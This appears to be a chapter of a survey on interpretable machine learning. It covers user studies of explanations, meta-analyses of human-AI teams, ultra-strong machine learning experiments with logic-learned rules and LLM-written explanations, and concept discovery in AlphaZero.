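A hospital can train an additive model and a strong opaque one on the same records of its own patients to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using the readable one, which an average ranking cannot show. If the two are nearly equal in accuracy, Rudin's case for using the readable model is hard to rebut. If the opaque model is clearly better, the hospital has to weigh the extra correct predictions against the risk of errors like the asthma rule, which testing on held-back records would not reveal. This comparison is rarely available for photographs, speech and ordinary text, because no readable model is nearly as accurate.

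## Whether simple models and explanations help their users, since 2001

A hospital may find that a readable model is as accurate as the best opaque one and still not know whether the model will help its doctors make better decisions. The doctors may like the model but ignore its advice, or trust it even when it is wrong. They may learn to predict its output but still overlook its mistakes. Experimenters have measured liking, trust, prediction and the quality of decisions, and a good result on one has often not meant a good result on the others.

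### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do. In a real-task test, a model's intended users do their own work with it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients while researchers count the errors. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend checking how much a human colleague's explanation would have helped. In a simplified test, members of the public do a smaller task, such as predicting a model's output or choosing the better of two explanations. This kind of test costs less, and researchers have more control over its difficulty.

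In other tests, researchers measure a property of the model without involving people, as Craven and Shavlik did when they counted the questions in their trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

Most researchers have not done those experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggested a test with people, such as "user interview" or "human feedback", and read the 253 papers that contained one. Of these, 128 reported a study with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

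The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers and their list of phrases left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. They reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested a method with users. The two figures come from different selections of papers, so the exact share remains uncertain, but such tests are a small minority in both.

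Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, and a "yes" shows at most that they liked the explanation. Others had participants compare the method with an alternative that contained grammatical errors.

### What slows readers down

In 2011 Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in a credit-scoring task. People answered questions more accurately with tables than with trees or rules, and they also preferred tables. This preference may not hold for other tasks, since an earlier study of games had found that people preferred trees to tables.

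Huysmans and colleagues also found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when models were larger. This supports the usual practice of measuring comprehensibility by size. However, the connection was weaker in parts of the study, and the researchers did not report how much their participants knew about credit.

A designer can make a model larger by adding rules, lengthening them, repeating conditions or defining new terms. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied these separately. Their participants recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. A typical rule specified what to offer an alien who was calm when the weather was sunny. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning program.

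Participants used the rules to work out a suitable recommendation, to check whether a given recommendation was suitable, and to decide whether it would still be suitable if one fact about the alien changed. Lage and colleagues recorded the participants' speed and accuracy and asked them how easy each set of rules was to use. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and the pattern was similar for meals and medicines and across all three tasks.

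An earlier report on this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), covers only the checking task. Adding rules slowed people more than making rules longer did. If several rules mention an alien who is grumpy in the rain, a designer can shorten them by defining a new concept, "gloomy", to mean "grumpy and rainy". To the researchers' surprise, people were faster and more satisfied when the rules spelled out the combination each time, presumably because they did not have to look up the definition.

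This may be weaker evidence than it seems against structured induction, in which Shapiro's experts built large rules out of named parts, because a chess player already knows what a double attack is, while the participants had only just met each new term. Each question was also about a different alien, so they had little reason to remember anything. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work through a logic program faster. A named concept probably saves effort when readers already know it or will use the model long enough to learn it.

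### Which rules people accept

Doctors can understand a rule and still refuse to use it because it contradicts what they know. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, ran a rule-learning program on two medical datasets, one for dementia screening and one for assessing the risk of intellectual disability, with and without monotonicity constraints. These constraints stop a rule from treating a fact as evidence for the opposite of what it usually indicates. With them, a low score on a memory test could count as evidence for dementia but never against it. Without them, a program may include a reversed condition because it happens to separate a handful of patients.

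The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others. Medical experts who saw both kinds said they would, on average, be more willing to use the constrained ones in practice. The study did not measure whether the rules made the experts' diagnoses more accurate.

Agreement with medical knowledge is also an imperfect guide to whether a rule is right. A doctor who relied on it would have rejected the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients, but could also reject a surprising discovery that was true. A monotonicity constraint would have prevented the asthma rule only if a doctor had set its direction, because a program that inferred from the hospital's records whether asthma raises or lowers risk would have kept the rule.

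Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish a rule's comprehensibility from its plausibility, which is how likely people are to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days is easy to apply but implausible.

In a study of what makes a rule plausible, 390 online workers made nearly 3,000 judgments. In the experiment on length, workers saw pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The instructions told workers to pick the rule that seemed more plausible, without checking the facts. The workers showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they tended to prefer longer ones.

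One rule learned from the mushroom data classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the long rule more convincing because it sounds more like a description of a particular kind of mushroom. A person picking mushrooms would get an answer faster from the short one.

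Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that covers it. If the fallacy explains the preference, a designer could make a rule more persuasive by adding conditions that don't improve its accuracy. But the workers were judging subjects they had no expertise in, and experts might be less swayed by detail.

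### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

One reason to give people a readable model is that they should then be able to tell when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants had a model that was a weighted sum of only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight facts about the apartment. Half of each group could see the weights, and half saw only the prediction. The two models were almost equally accurate and gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the experiment except one.

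In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced twelve apartments, and about a fifth of these people had no model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-fact formula. On typical apartments, all the groups would have done better on average if they had accepted the model's prediction unchanged.

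Participants who saw the two-fact formula reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to those predictions than other participants' estimates were. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both formulas added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their price for this apartment was $700,000 higher than for an identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

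People who could see the model's weights had the number responsible for its mistake on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that displaying the weights drew their attention away from the apartment itself. These people had also just worked out roughly what the model would predict, and they may have stayed close to that guess because it was still visible when they gave their own estimate. People who could not see the weights tended to assume that the model would account for the odd layout, so they started from a lower figure.

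The third experiment changed the order. A thousand people priced all twelve apartments before they knew that a model would be involved, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. To measure how far they moved, the researchers used the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-fact formula and people who had the hidden eight-fact one. But this time people who could see the formula's weights were no worse at correcting predictions for the strange apartments, possibly because they had already formed their own view of each apartment.

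In the last experiment, half of 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, among participants who were not warned, those who could see the formula corrected the price less than those who could not. With the warning, both groups made larger corrections, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

These experiments are unusually strong because the samples were large and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They show that people who can predict a model's output can still miss its errors. However, they tested only one kind of model, and the participants were members of the public who received a flat fee however well they did. People with relevant expertise, such as estate agents, might have noticed the third bathroom at once.

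The experiments also give a reason to prefer readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had read their model's weights, so they knew that extra bathrooms would mislead it, and they used this knowledge to design the strange apartment. A person who studies a formula at leisure can find a fault that people miss when they apply it to one case after another. Caruana's group found the errors in their pneumonia model this way, by studying its curves. A hospital might therefore do best to have experts inspect a readable model before anyone uses it, and to show users a warning about unusual patients instead of a page of weights.

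Simple formulas are also safer to display than complicated ones. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, and their own estimates were the least accurate.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

Many researchers test an explanation by asking people to predict the system's output from it, or by asking whether they trust the system. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, checked whether such tests show how well people decide. (Their abstract contains none of the phrases that Suh and colleagues searched for, so the 2025 count probably missed this study.)

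Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI system answered the question and was right three times out of four. Its explanation was either photographs of four meals that it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw each kind of explanation for half of the meals.

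In one experiment, 183 people had to predict the system's answer. In another, 102 people had to answer the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the system's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
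| **Answering the question themselves** | | |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the photographs when they had to predict the system and the ingredient lists when they had to decide for themselves. Their trust shifted in the same way. But the photographs were better for catching the system's errors. In one case the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the plate with the four "similar" meals could see the mistake. The prediction test did not reveal this advantage, because people predicted the system equally well with either explanation.

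Buçinca and colleagues think the results reversed because the two tasks demand different amounts of effort. Predicting a system's answer requires studying its explanation, but a person who only has to answer a question can skim the explanation and accept the advice. Participants in the prediction experiment had found the ingredient lists more demanding. Those who had to decide may have taken the lists as a sign of competence without working through them. When the researchers asked another eleven people to think aloud while deciding, eight preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them pay attention, but eleven people are too few to establish this.

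Explanations did raise accuracy in the second experiment. Participants answered 46% of the questions correctly without help, 68% with the system's answers, and 74% with answers and explanations. But the system alone scored 75%, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have done about as well. Without help, participants also did slightly worse than guessing, so they had a lot to gain from almost any advice. A dietitian would have started with a much higher score and so had less to gain.

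Trust is an even less reliable measure when an explanation is false. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation hid the bias as when a truthful one revealed it.

They also cite work by Green and Chen, who compared several ways of giving people a computer's advice. People decided most accurately when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This agrees with the third apartment experiment and suggests that the order in which people see things can matter as much as the form of the explanation.

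### People and machines deciding together

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes and used tasks invented for the purpose. Researchers can check whether the results are typical by pooling many experiments in a meta-analysis. The largest and most recent, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 earlier experiments, most of them with other kinds of AI.

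Both analyses report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If people working alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means people with AI average about 65.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
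| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of adding an explanation | no significant difference | larger gains over people alone |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital needs the first comparison, which shows whether the machine helps the doctor. If the machine could act alone, the second comparison shows what its owner loses by involving a person.

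The 2026 figure of −0.35 is less certain than the size of the analysis suggests, because only 54 of its 451 experiments had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changed the figure to −0.20. AI agents also did nearly all the work of searching for papers, reading them and extracting numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call these checks too small to establish how reliable the process was. A second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. The close match with the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies, makes a serious error less likely.

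Over all the experiments in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). They describe a study that used the same design, with AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, and the AI alone was again right 73% of the time.

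A likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to rely on their own judgement. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. People who could not tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding which suggestions to reject. If this reason is right, people will add less to the accuracy of decisions as AI systems overtake them at more tasks, unless the work is organised differently. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a job, but it compared different experiments, so it does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

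The same caution applies to explanations. In 2024 researchers found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, and they suggested that others put less effort into studying either. An average over all kinds of explanation can hide differences between them, such as the one between the photographs of meals and the ingredient lists. In the 2026 analysis, gains over people alone were larger where the AI gave explanations. But the analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about the rule lists and additive models that Rudin and Caruana recommend.

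A larger gain over people working alone also does not show that anyone understood the explanation. When the AI is more accurate than its users, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree with the AI more often will raise their scores. Researchers can tell persuasion from understanding only if they report separate results for the cases where the AI was wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues did with the meals.

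## Whether people learn from machine-learned rules, since 2017

Another way to tell understanding from persuasion is to test people without the machine. If they do a task better on their own after studying what a program learned, they must have learned something themselves. Michie's ultra-strong criterion, set out in 1988, requires this improvement. In 2016 Stephen Muggleton, by then at Imperial College London, and Ute Schmid, at the University of Bamberg, began a series of experiments to test it. They used inductive logic programming, which Muggleton had developed after Duce and which produces rules that people can read.

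### Rules about family relations

ID3 describes each case by a fixed list of features. Inductive logic programming instead learns relations between things, such as "X is a grandparent of Y". The program starts with background facts, pairs for which the relation holds, and pairs for which it does not. It searches for rules that, combined with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

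*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2018) gives a very small example in which John is the father of Mary, and Mary is the mother of Harry. A program has to learn a relation p after being told that p holds between John and Harry but not between John and Mary. The rule "p(X, Y) if X is the father of some Z, and Z is the mother of Y" gets both pairs right, while "p(X, Y) if X is the father of Y" gets both wrong. With examples from more families, the program would need four rules like the first, one for each combination of father and mother.

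It could also define a helper relation:

- p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
- p1(X, Y) if X is the father of Y
- p1(X, Y) if X is the mother of Y

A person would call p1 "parent" and p "grandparent". Logicians call relations predicates, so researchers call this step predicate invention. A relation spanning n generations needs 2ⁿ rules without the helper (32 for five generations), but never more than three with it.

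Metagol, the program used in several of these experiments, learns rules by filling in templates such as "P(x, y) if Q(x, z) and R(z, y)". It tries known relations in place of Q and R, and it can also insert a new name, such as p1, and look for rules that define it. In Duce, a person named each new concept, but a reader of Metagol's rules has to work out what p1 means.

### Whether invented concepts help

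Schmid and colleagues published the first experiment in 2017. In it, 78 cognitive science students answered questions about short family-tree programs. All had taken a course in Prolog, a language for writing logic programs. Half saw the words "father" and "mother", and half saw the codes q1 and q2. Each student had a helper relation in two of the four programs. Half had to say what relation a program described before answering questions about it, and the others did so afterwards.

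Familiar words made the programs easier to understand, but helper relations generally did not. The most favourable result for helpers was on great-grandparents, where students who saw codes and named the relation last answered about 1.6 more of the seven questions correctly with the helper. This is weak evidence, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time and this was one of several comparisons.

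Students who recognised a relation had scored much higher, perhaps only because better students did well on both tasks. If recognition itself helped, asking students to name the relation first should have raised their scores, but it did not. This result is inconclusive because the students in Schmid's other group may have named the relation in their heads anyway. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students in London, some wrote down names for the relations before answering, although nobody had asked them to.

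The program was still on the screen when the questions began, so the experiment tested whether students could use a program in front of them, which is easier than remembering it.

### Why a control group needs the same examples

All of these students saw a program, so their scores could not show whether it taught them more than examples would have. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, write the explanatory effect as a difference:

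E_ex = C_ex − C

C is people's average accuracy on new cases after briefly studying a set of examples, E. C_ex is people's average accuracy on new cases after briefly studying an explanation based on M(E), which is what the machine learned from E.

Suppose people score 40% before a lesson that includes an explanation and 70% after it, while a control group that sees the same examples without the explanation reaches 65%. The explanation then accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point gain, and the rest comes from the examples and practice. The control group has to see the same examples because people would have had to learn from them without the machine.

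### The first demonstration, 2018

In the second experiment of *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, the researchers disguised "grandparent" as a fact about chemistry. Substances had codes such as "ab" and "ac", two kinds of reaction replaced "father" and "mother", and the students had to work out which pairs were "exothermic". Muggleton (2024), in *Inductive Programming Lecture 6 Comprehensibility*, prints the four rules that Metagol learned, one for each combination of the two reactions. The rules use no invented helper.

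Forty-three undergraduates with a good background in logic and Prolog took part. One group of 22 studied the examples, tried to state the rule and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a similar test. The other 21 did an unrelated task first, then saw the rules and took the second test.

Only 13 of the 22 students tried to write down a rule, and one got it right. The average scores below exclude that student.

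| | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| First group, after studying the examples | 1.76 |
| First group, after also seeing the rules | 5.24 |
| Second group, after seeing the rules | 4.33 |

The first group's improvement could be partly due to practice, so comparing the two groups is fairer. That comparison gives an explanatory effect of 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points. Including the student who found the rule would raise the score for examples alone to only 2.00. The researchers called this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

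The size of the effect depends partly on how willing the students were to guess. If the questions followed the family-tree test, five had two possible answers and two had four, apart from "don't know". Someone who guessed every time would then average 3 out of 7. The students who had only examples scored well below that, presumably because they often chose "don't know". If they had guessed instead, the effect would have been about 1.3 questions.

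The experiment is good evidence that people with some training in logic can apply a machine-learned rule they would probably not have found themselves. This meets Michie's criterion, but it is not very surprising that people given the rule do better than people who have to discover it. It would be more useful to know when a rule fails to help.

### A disguised game of noughts and crosses

To study whether people learn from machine-learned rules, Ai and colleagues used MIPlain, a program that learned to win at noughts and crosses. They gave it the legal moves, a test for a finished line and the concept of a "pair", meaning two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. From these it learned how to win in one, two or three moves.

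They first tried to teach these rules with the ordinary game, in three trials with London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers. The explanations had no consistent effect. Most of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information.

The researchers therefore designed the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory contains one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to the rows of a noughts and crosses board, and the resources to its columns and diagonals, so the two games have the same winning moves. But few people would notice this, so knowing noughts and crosses would be of little use to them.

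Each person chose moves in fifteen positions, practised on nine more and was tested on another fifteen. During practice everybody learned which of two moves was correct. Half of them also saw an explanation in words and pictures, adapted from MIPlain's rules. For a win in two, for example, the explanation was that the right move creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, so the opponent can block only one pair.

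Ninety online workers took part. The researchers compared 58 whose first scores were close to the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

| Position | What the learned rule requires | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Scores were higher (p = 0.028) |
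| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent's block leaves a win in two | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

A separate trial with students in Bamberg found no clear effect, but it compared seven people with two, which is too few to learn much from.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a pair of limits on when a learned rule can help people. Michie gave no test for whether a program was inside his human window, and these limits are an attempt to provide one.

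The first limit concerns how much a person has to take in. If S is the set of all the rule sets that the learner could have produced, the explanation is harmful when S is too large:

E_ex < 0 if |S| > B, where B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of templates, p is the number of relations available, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules that everybody in the group can understand. MIPlain had four templates, two relevant relations and at most two conditions per rule, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 ways to write each rule. People who can understand two rules can handle 32², or 1,024, possibilities, and people who can understand four can handle about a million. The full strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion possibilities.

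The second limit concerns the effort of using a rule. An explanation does not help unless it makes the work easier:

E_ex ≤ 0 if Cog(M(E), x) ≥ CogP(E, M̄, φ, x)

Cog is the effort needed to answer question x with the learned rules. CogP is the effort needed to answer it with a solution, learned by M̄, that uses as few of the available concepts, φ, as possible. In the game, this solution uses only the legal moves and the test for a win, so a player has to work out everything else by looking ahead.

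The cost is a count of symbols. A noughts and crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. To find a legal move, a person considers the request for a move, the board and an unknown result (12 symbols), then the same request with the boards before and after the move (21), and finally notes that the move is legal (1). The total is 34.

The second limit explains the results in the easiest positions. Anyone who knows the rules of the game already looks for a move that completes a line, so the explanation saves no effort. The screen also highlighted any two cells or resources that could lead to a win. For a win in two moves, counting pairs takes less effort than imagining the opponent's replies, and two rules are few enough to learn. The rule for a win in three moves would also save effort, but the researchers suggest that people learned only part of it. Someone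 who remembered "make one pair" but not the rest could easily choose a pair that does not lead to a win.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it very well. The researchers estimated n afterwards, from what other participants in the same experiment wrote about their moves. Online workers rarely mentioned more than one of the conditions for a win in three, and students rarely mentioned more than two. The researchers inferred that online workers could manage two rules and students four. A stronger test would be to measure n first and then predict which explanations would do harm. The formula also adds less than it seems to, because if the templates and relations stay the same, it reduces to the claim that a strategy is harmful if it has more than n rules.

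### The order of lessons

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, it might help to teach them a complicated method in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, which puts items in order by treating each one as a row of its own and then repeatedly merging pairs of rows. For example, 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 becomes 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3, then 2–4–5–6 and 1–3, and finally 1–2–3–4–5–6. To merge two rows, a person compares the first item in each, moves the smaller one to a new row and repeats until one row is empty.

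A version of Metagol learned rules for merging and sorting. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Half of each group saw explanations of merging based on Metagol's rules, but nobody saw an explanation of sorting. The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the results of the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average.

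They scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one. A perfect order scored 1, while the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 would score 0.66. The averages below are approximate and are calculated from the scores and frequencies the researchers report for different sorting methods.

| Lessons | Explanations of merging | People | Average sorting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first | Yes | 20 | 0.75 |
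| Merging first | No | 20 | 0.83 |
| Sorting first | Yes | 20 | 0.71 |
| Sorting first | No | 19 | 0.70 |

People who learned merging first did significantly better at sorting. The explanations made no significant difference to either task. Among people who learned merging first, those without explanations had the higher average.

Even the effect of lesson order is uncertain. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned sorting first had a merging lesson between their sorting practice and the test. They may have done worse because they had forgotten more, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not completely rule this out.

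The researchers also compared each person's weighings with those of 24 sorting algorithms. Among people who learned merging first, with explanations, 7 used something like quicksort at least once in practice and 13 did so in the test. Quicksort divides the items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen item, then sorts each group. They saw this use of quicksort as evidence that the lessons led people to discover an efficient method.

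But there were four sorting problems in practice and eight in the test, so people had twice as many chances to use any method in the test. Quicksort's share of all the problems rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. The apparent change was even larger in the group that learned sorting first without explanations, where the number of people who used insertion sort, which adds one item at a time to a sorted row, rose from 7 to 18. Its share rose only from 18.4% to 24.3%.

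### Explanations written by language models

In all these experiments, researchers had either shown people the rules directly or turned them into explanations by hand. In the 2025 paper *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Lun Ai, Johannes Langer, Schmid and Muggleton tried to automate the writing of explanations with large language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text.

The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Exactly one gate was faulty, so the lamp was off. A person could supply power at a chosen point, and the lamp came on if the fault was before that point and stayed off if it was after. The best test therefore splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a split of four and four gives 1 bit of information, two and six gives 0.81, and one and seven gives 0.54. The researchers scored each choice by the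 information it gave, on a scale from 0 for a useless test to 1 for the best one available.

A logic learner called Hopper learned this strategy as five small programs, each from a single circuit and most building on earlier ones. Two language models specialised in code described the programs in English, and DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then combined the descriptions into an explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

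The judges gave these explanations higher scores than ones that a single model wrote without the descriptions. For the Island Game and merge sort, they also preferred explanations produced in the same way to the handmade ones from the earlier experiments. But they could miss serious mistakes. They gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation of the circuit task that recommended counting the gates before and after the test point, which does not work in general if the circuit has branches. The researchers therefore checked the highest-scoring quarter of the explanations themselves and chose one for each of three lessons.

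Of 150 people recruited online, six were excluded for taking too long. Of the remaining 144, 40 received no explanations, 62 received the ones written by language models, and 42 received short ones that an expert wrote based on the learned programs. Both kinds of explanation came with diagrams highlighted to match the programs' intermediate results. After the lessons, everyone chose the first test to make in three kinds of problem for which the same strategy works: five circuits, five systems of water pipes with a blockage, and five ordered lists containing a hidden number.

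| Problems | Probability of differences this large if the explanations had no effect |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 0.32 |
| Water flow | 0.85 |
| List search | 0.41 |

None of these differences is significant. A study with groups of this size would often miss a benefit of less than about half a standard deviation, so the language models' explanations may have helped a little. But there is no sign of the advantage we would have expected from the judges' scores.

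The researchers then looked at smaller groups, in what they call an exploratory analysis. Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, those with the expert's explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on the circuits than those with no explanation, and nearly as far above those with the language models' explanations. There is good reason for caution, because each comparison involved only about twenty people per group. The first problem also apparently came after the lessons, so the explanations could already have affected who counted as a strong starter. For list search, the expert's explanations helped strong starters who read slowly, but for water flow, they seemed to help those who read quickly, and only on difficult problems.

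The researchers think the language models' explanations were too complicated for the task. For the last lesson, the expert used 38 words to tell people to choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model used more than 300 and introduced a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Lage and colleagues had also found that new terms slowed readers down.

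Length may not be the only problem. In the second lesson, people had to work out which gates a test would rule out. The expert's explanation separated the gates that lead only to the test point from the rest. The language model's explanation instead grouped the gates that get power *only from* the test point. These groupings differ in a branching circuit. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which lights the lamp, and we supply power just after gate 1. If the lamp comes on, gate 1 must be faulty. The expert's grouping separates gate 1 from the other two. Taken literally, the language model's grouping puts all three together as possibly faulty, because none of them depends on the test point alone. The researchers chose this explanation because they considered it correct, but some readers may have learned the wrong method from it.

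Newer systems have since replaced all the language models in this study. They might write shorter or more accurate explanations, but the study gives no reason to trust their ratings of how well people would learn from those explanations.

### Teaching people what the researchers already knew

The clearest benefits in these experiments came from two simple rules, the disguised grandparent relation and the two-pairs rule in the Island Game. People learned both from a handful of examples and took the test almost immediately, so we don't know whether they would have remembered the rule a week later. Each later experiment used a new task, so none directly repeats an earlier one. Researchers from Imperial College and Bamberg ran most of this work, and the results would be more convincing if an unconnected group reproduced them.

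It is also unclear who would benefit. The students in the chemistry experiment already knew how to read logic programs. The adults who played ordinary noughts and crosses had little left to learn, while the school pupils found the same explanations too much to take in. An average explanatory effect for a mixed group could therefore hide benefit to some people and harm to others. Future studies would give better evidence than the subgroups in the 2025 study if they divided people by ability before the lesson and stated in advance what the researchers expected for each group.

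The researchers also knew the right answer before the machine learned it, so they could check the explanations and score the participants' answers. People have long understood grandparents, noughts and crosses, merge sort and halving the possibilities, and the researchers had to disguise some of these so that participants would not recognise them. An expert could therefore have taught the same lessons without machine learning, whereas Michie's criterion matters most when a machine has found something that the best human players or scientists do not know. Researchers later tried to teach chess grandmasters knowledge of this kind from the self-taught program AlphaZero.

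## Reading what large neural networks have learned, since 2022

AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. What it learned is in the weights of a large neural network, which nobody can read directly. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many patterns in the network corresponded to concepts chess players already used, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. A harder question is whether people can learn from a machine what no person already knows, a question Michie had encountered with Thompson's endgame table.

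### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's network

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's neural network for new chess concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

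To find v, they used the record of AlphaZero's search, which shows the line of play it preferred and lines it rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of a preferred line and a rejected one, the method looks for the v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The concept must therefore score at least as high at every point on the line AlphaZero chose. A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to exclude it. Minimising the sum sets most weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

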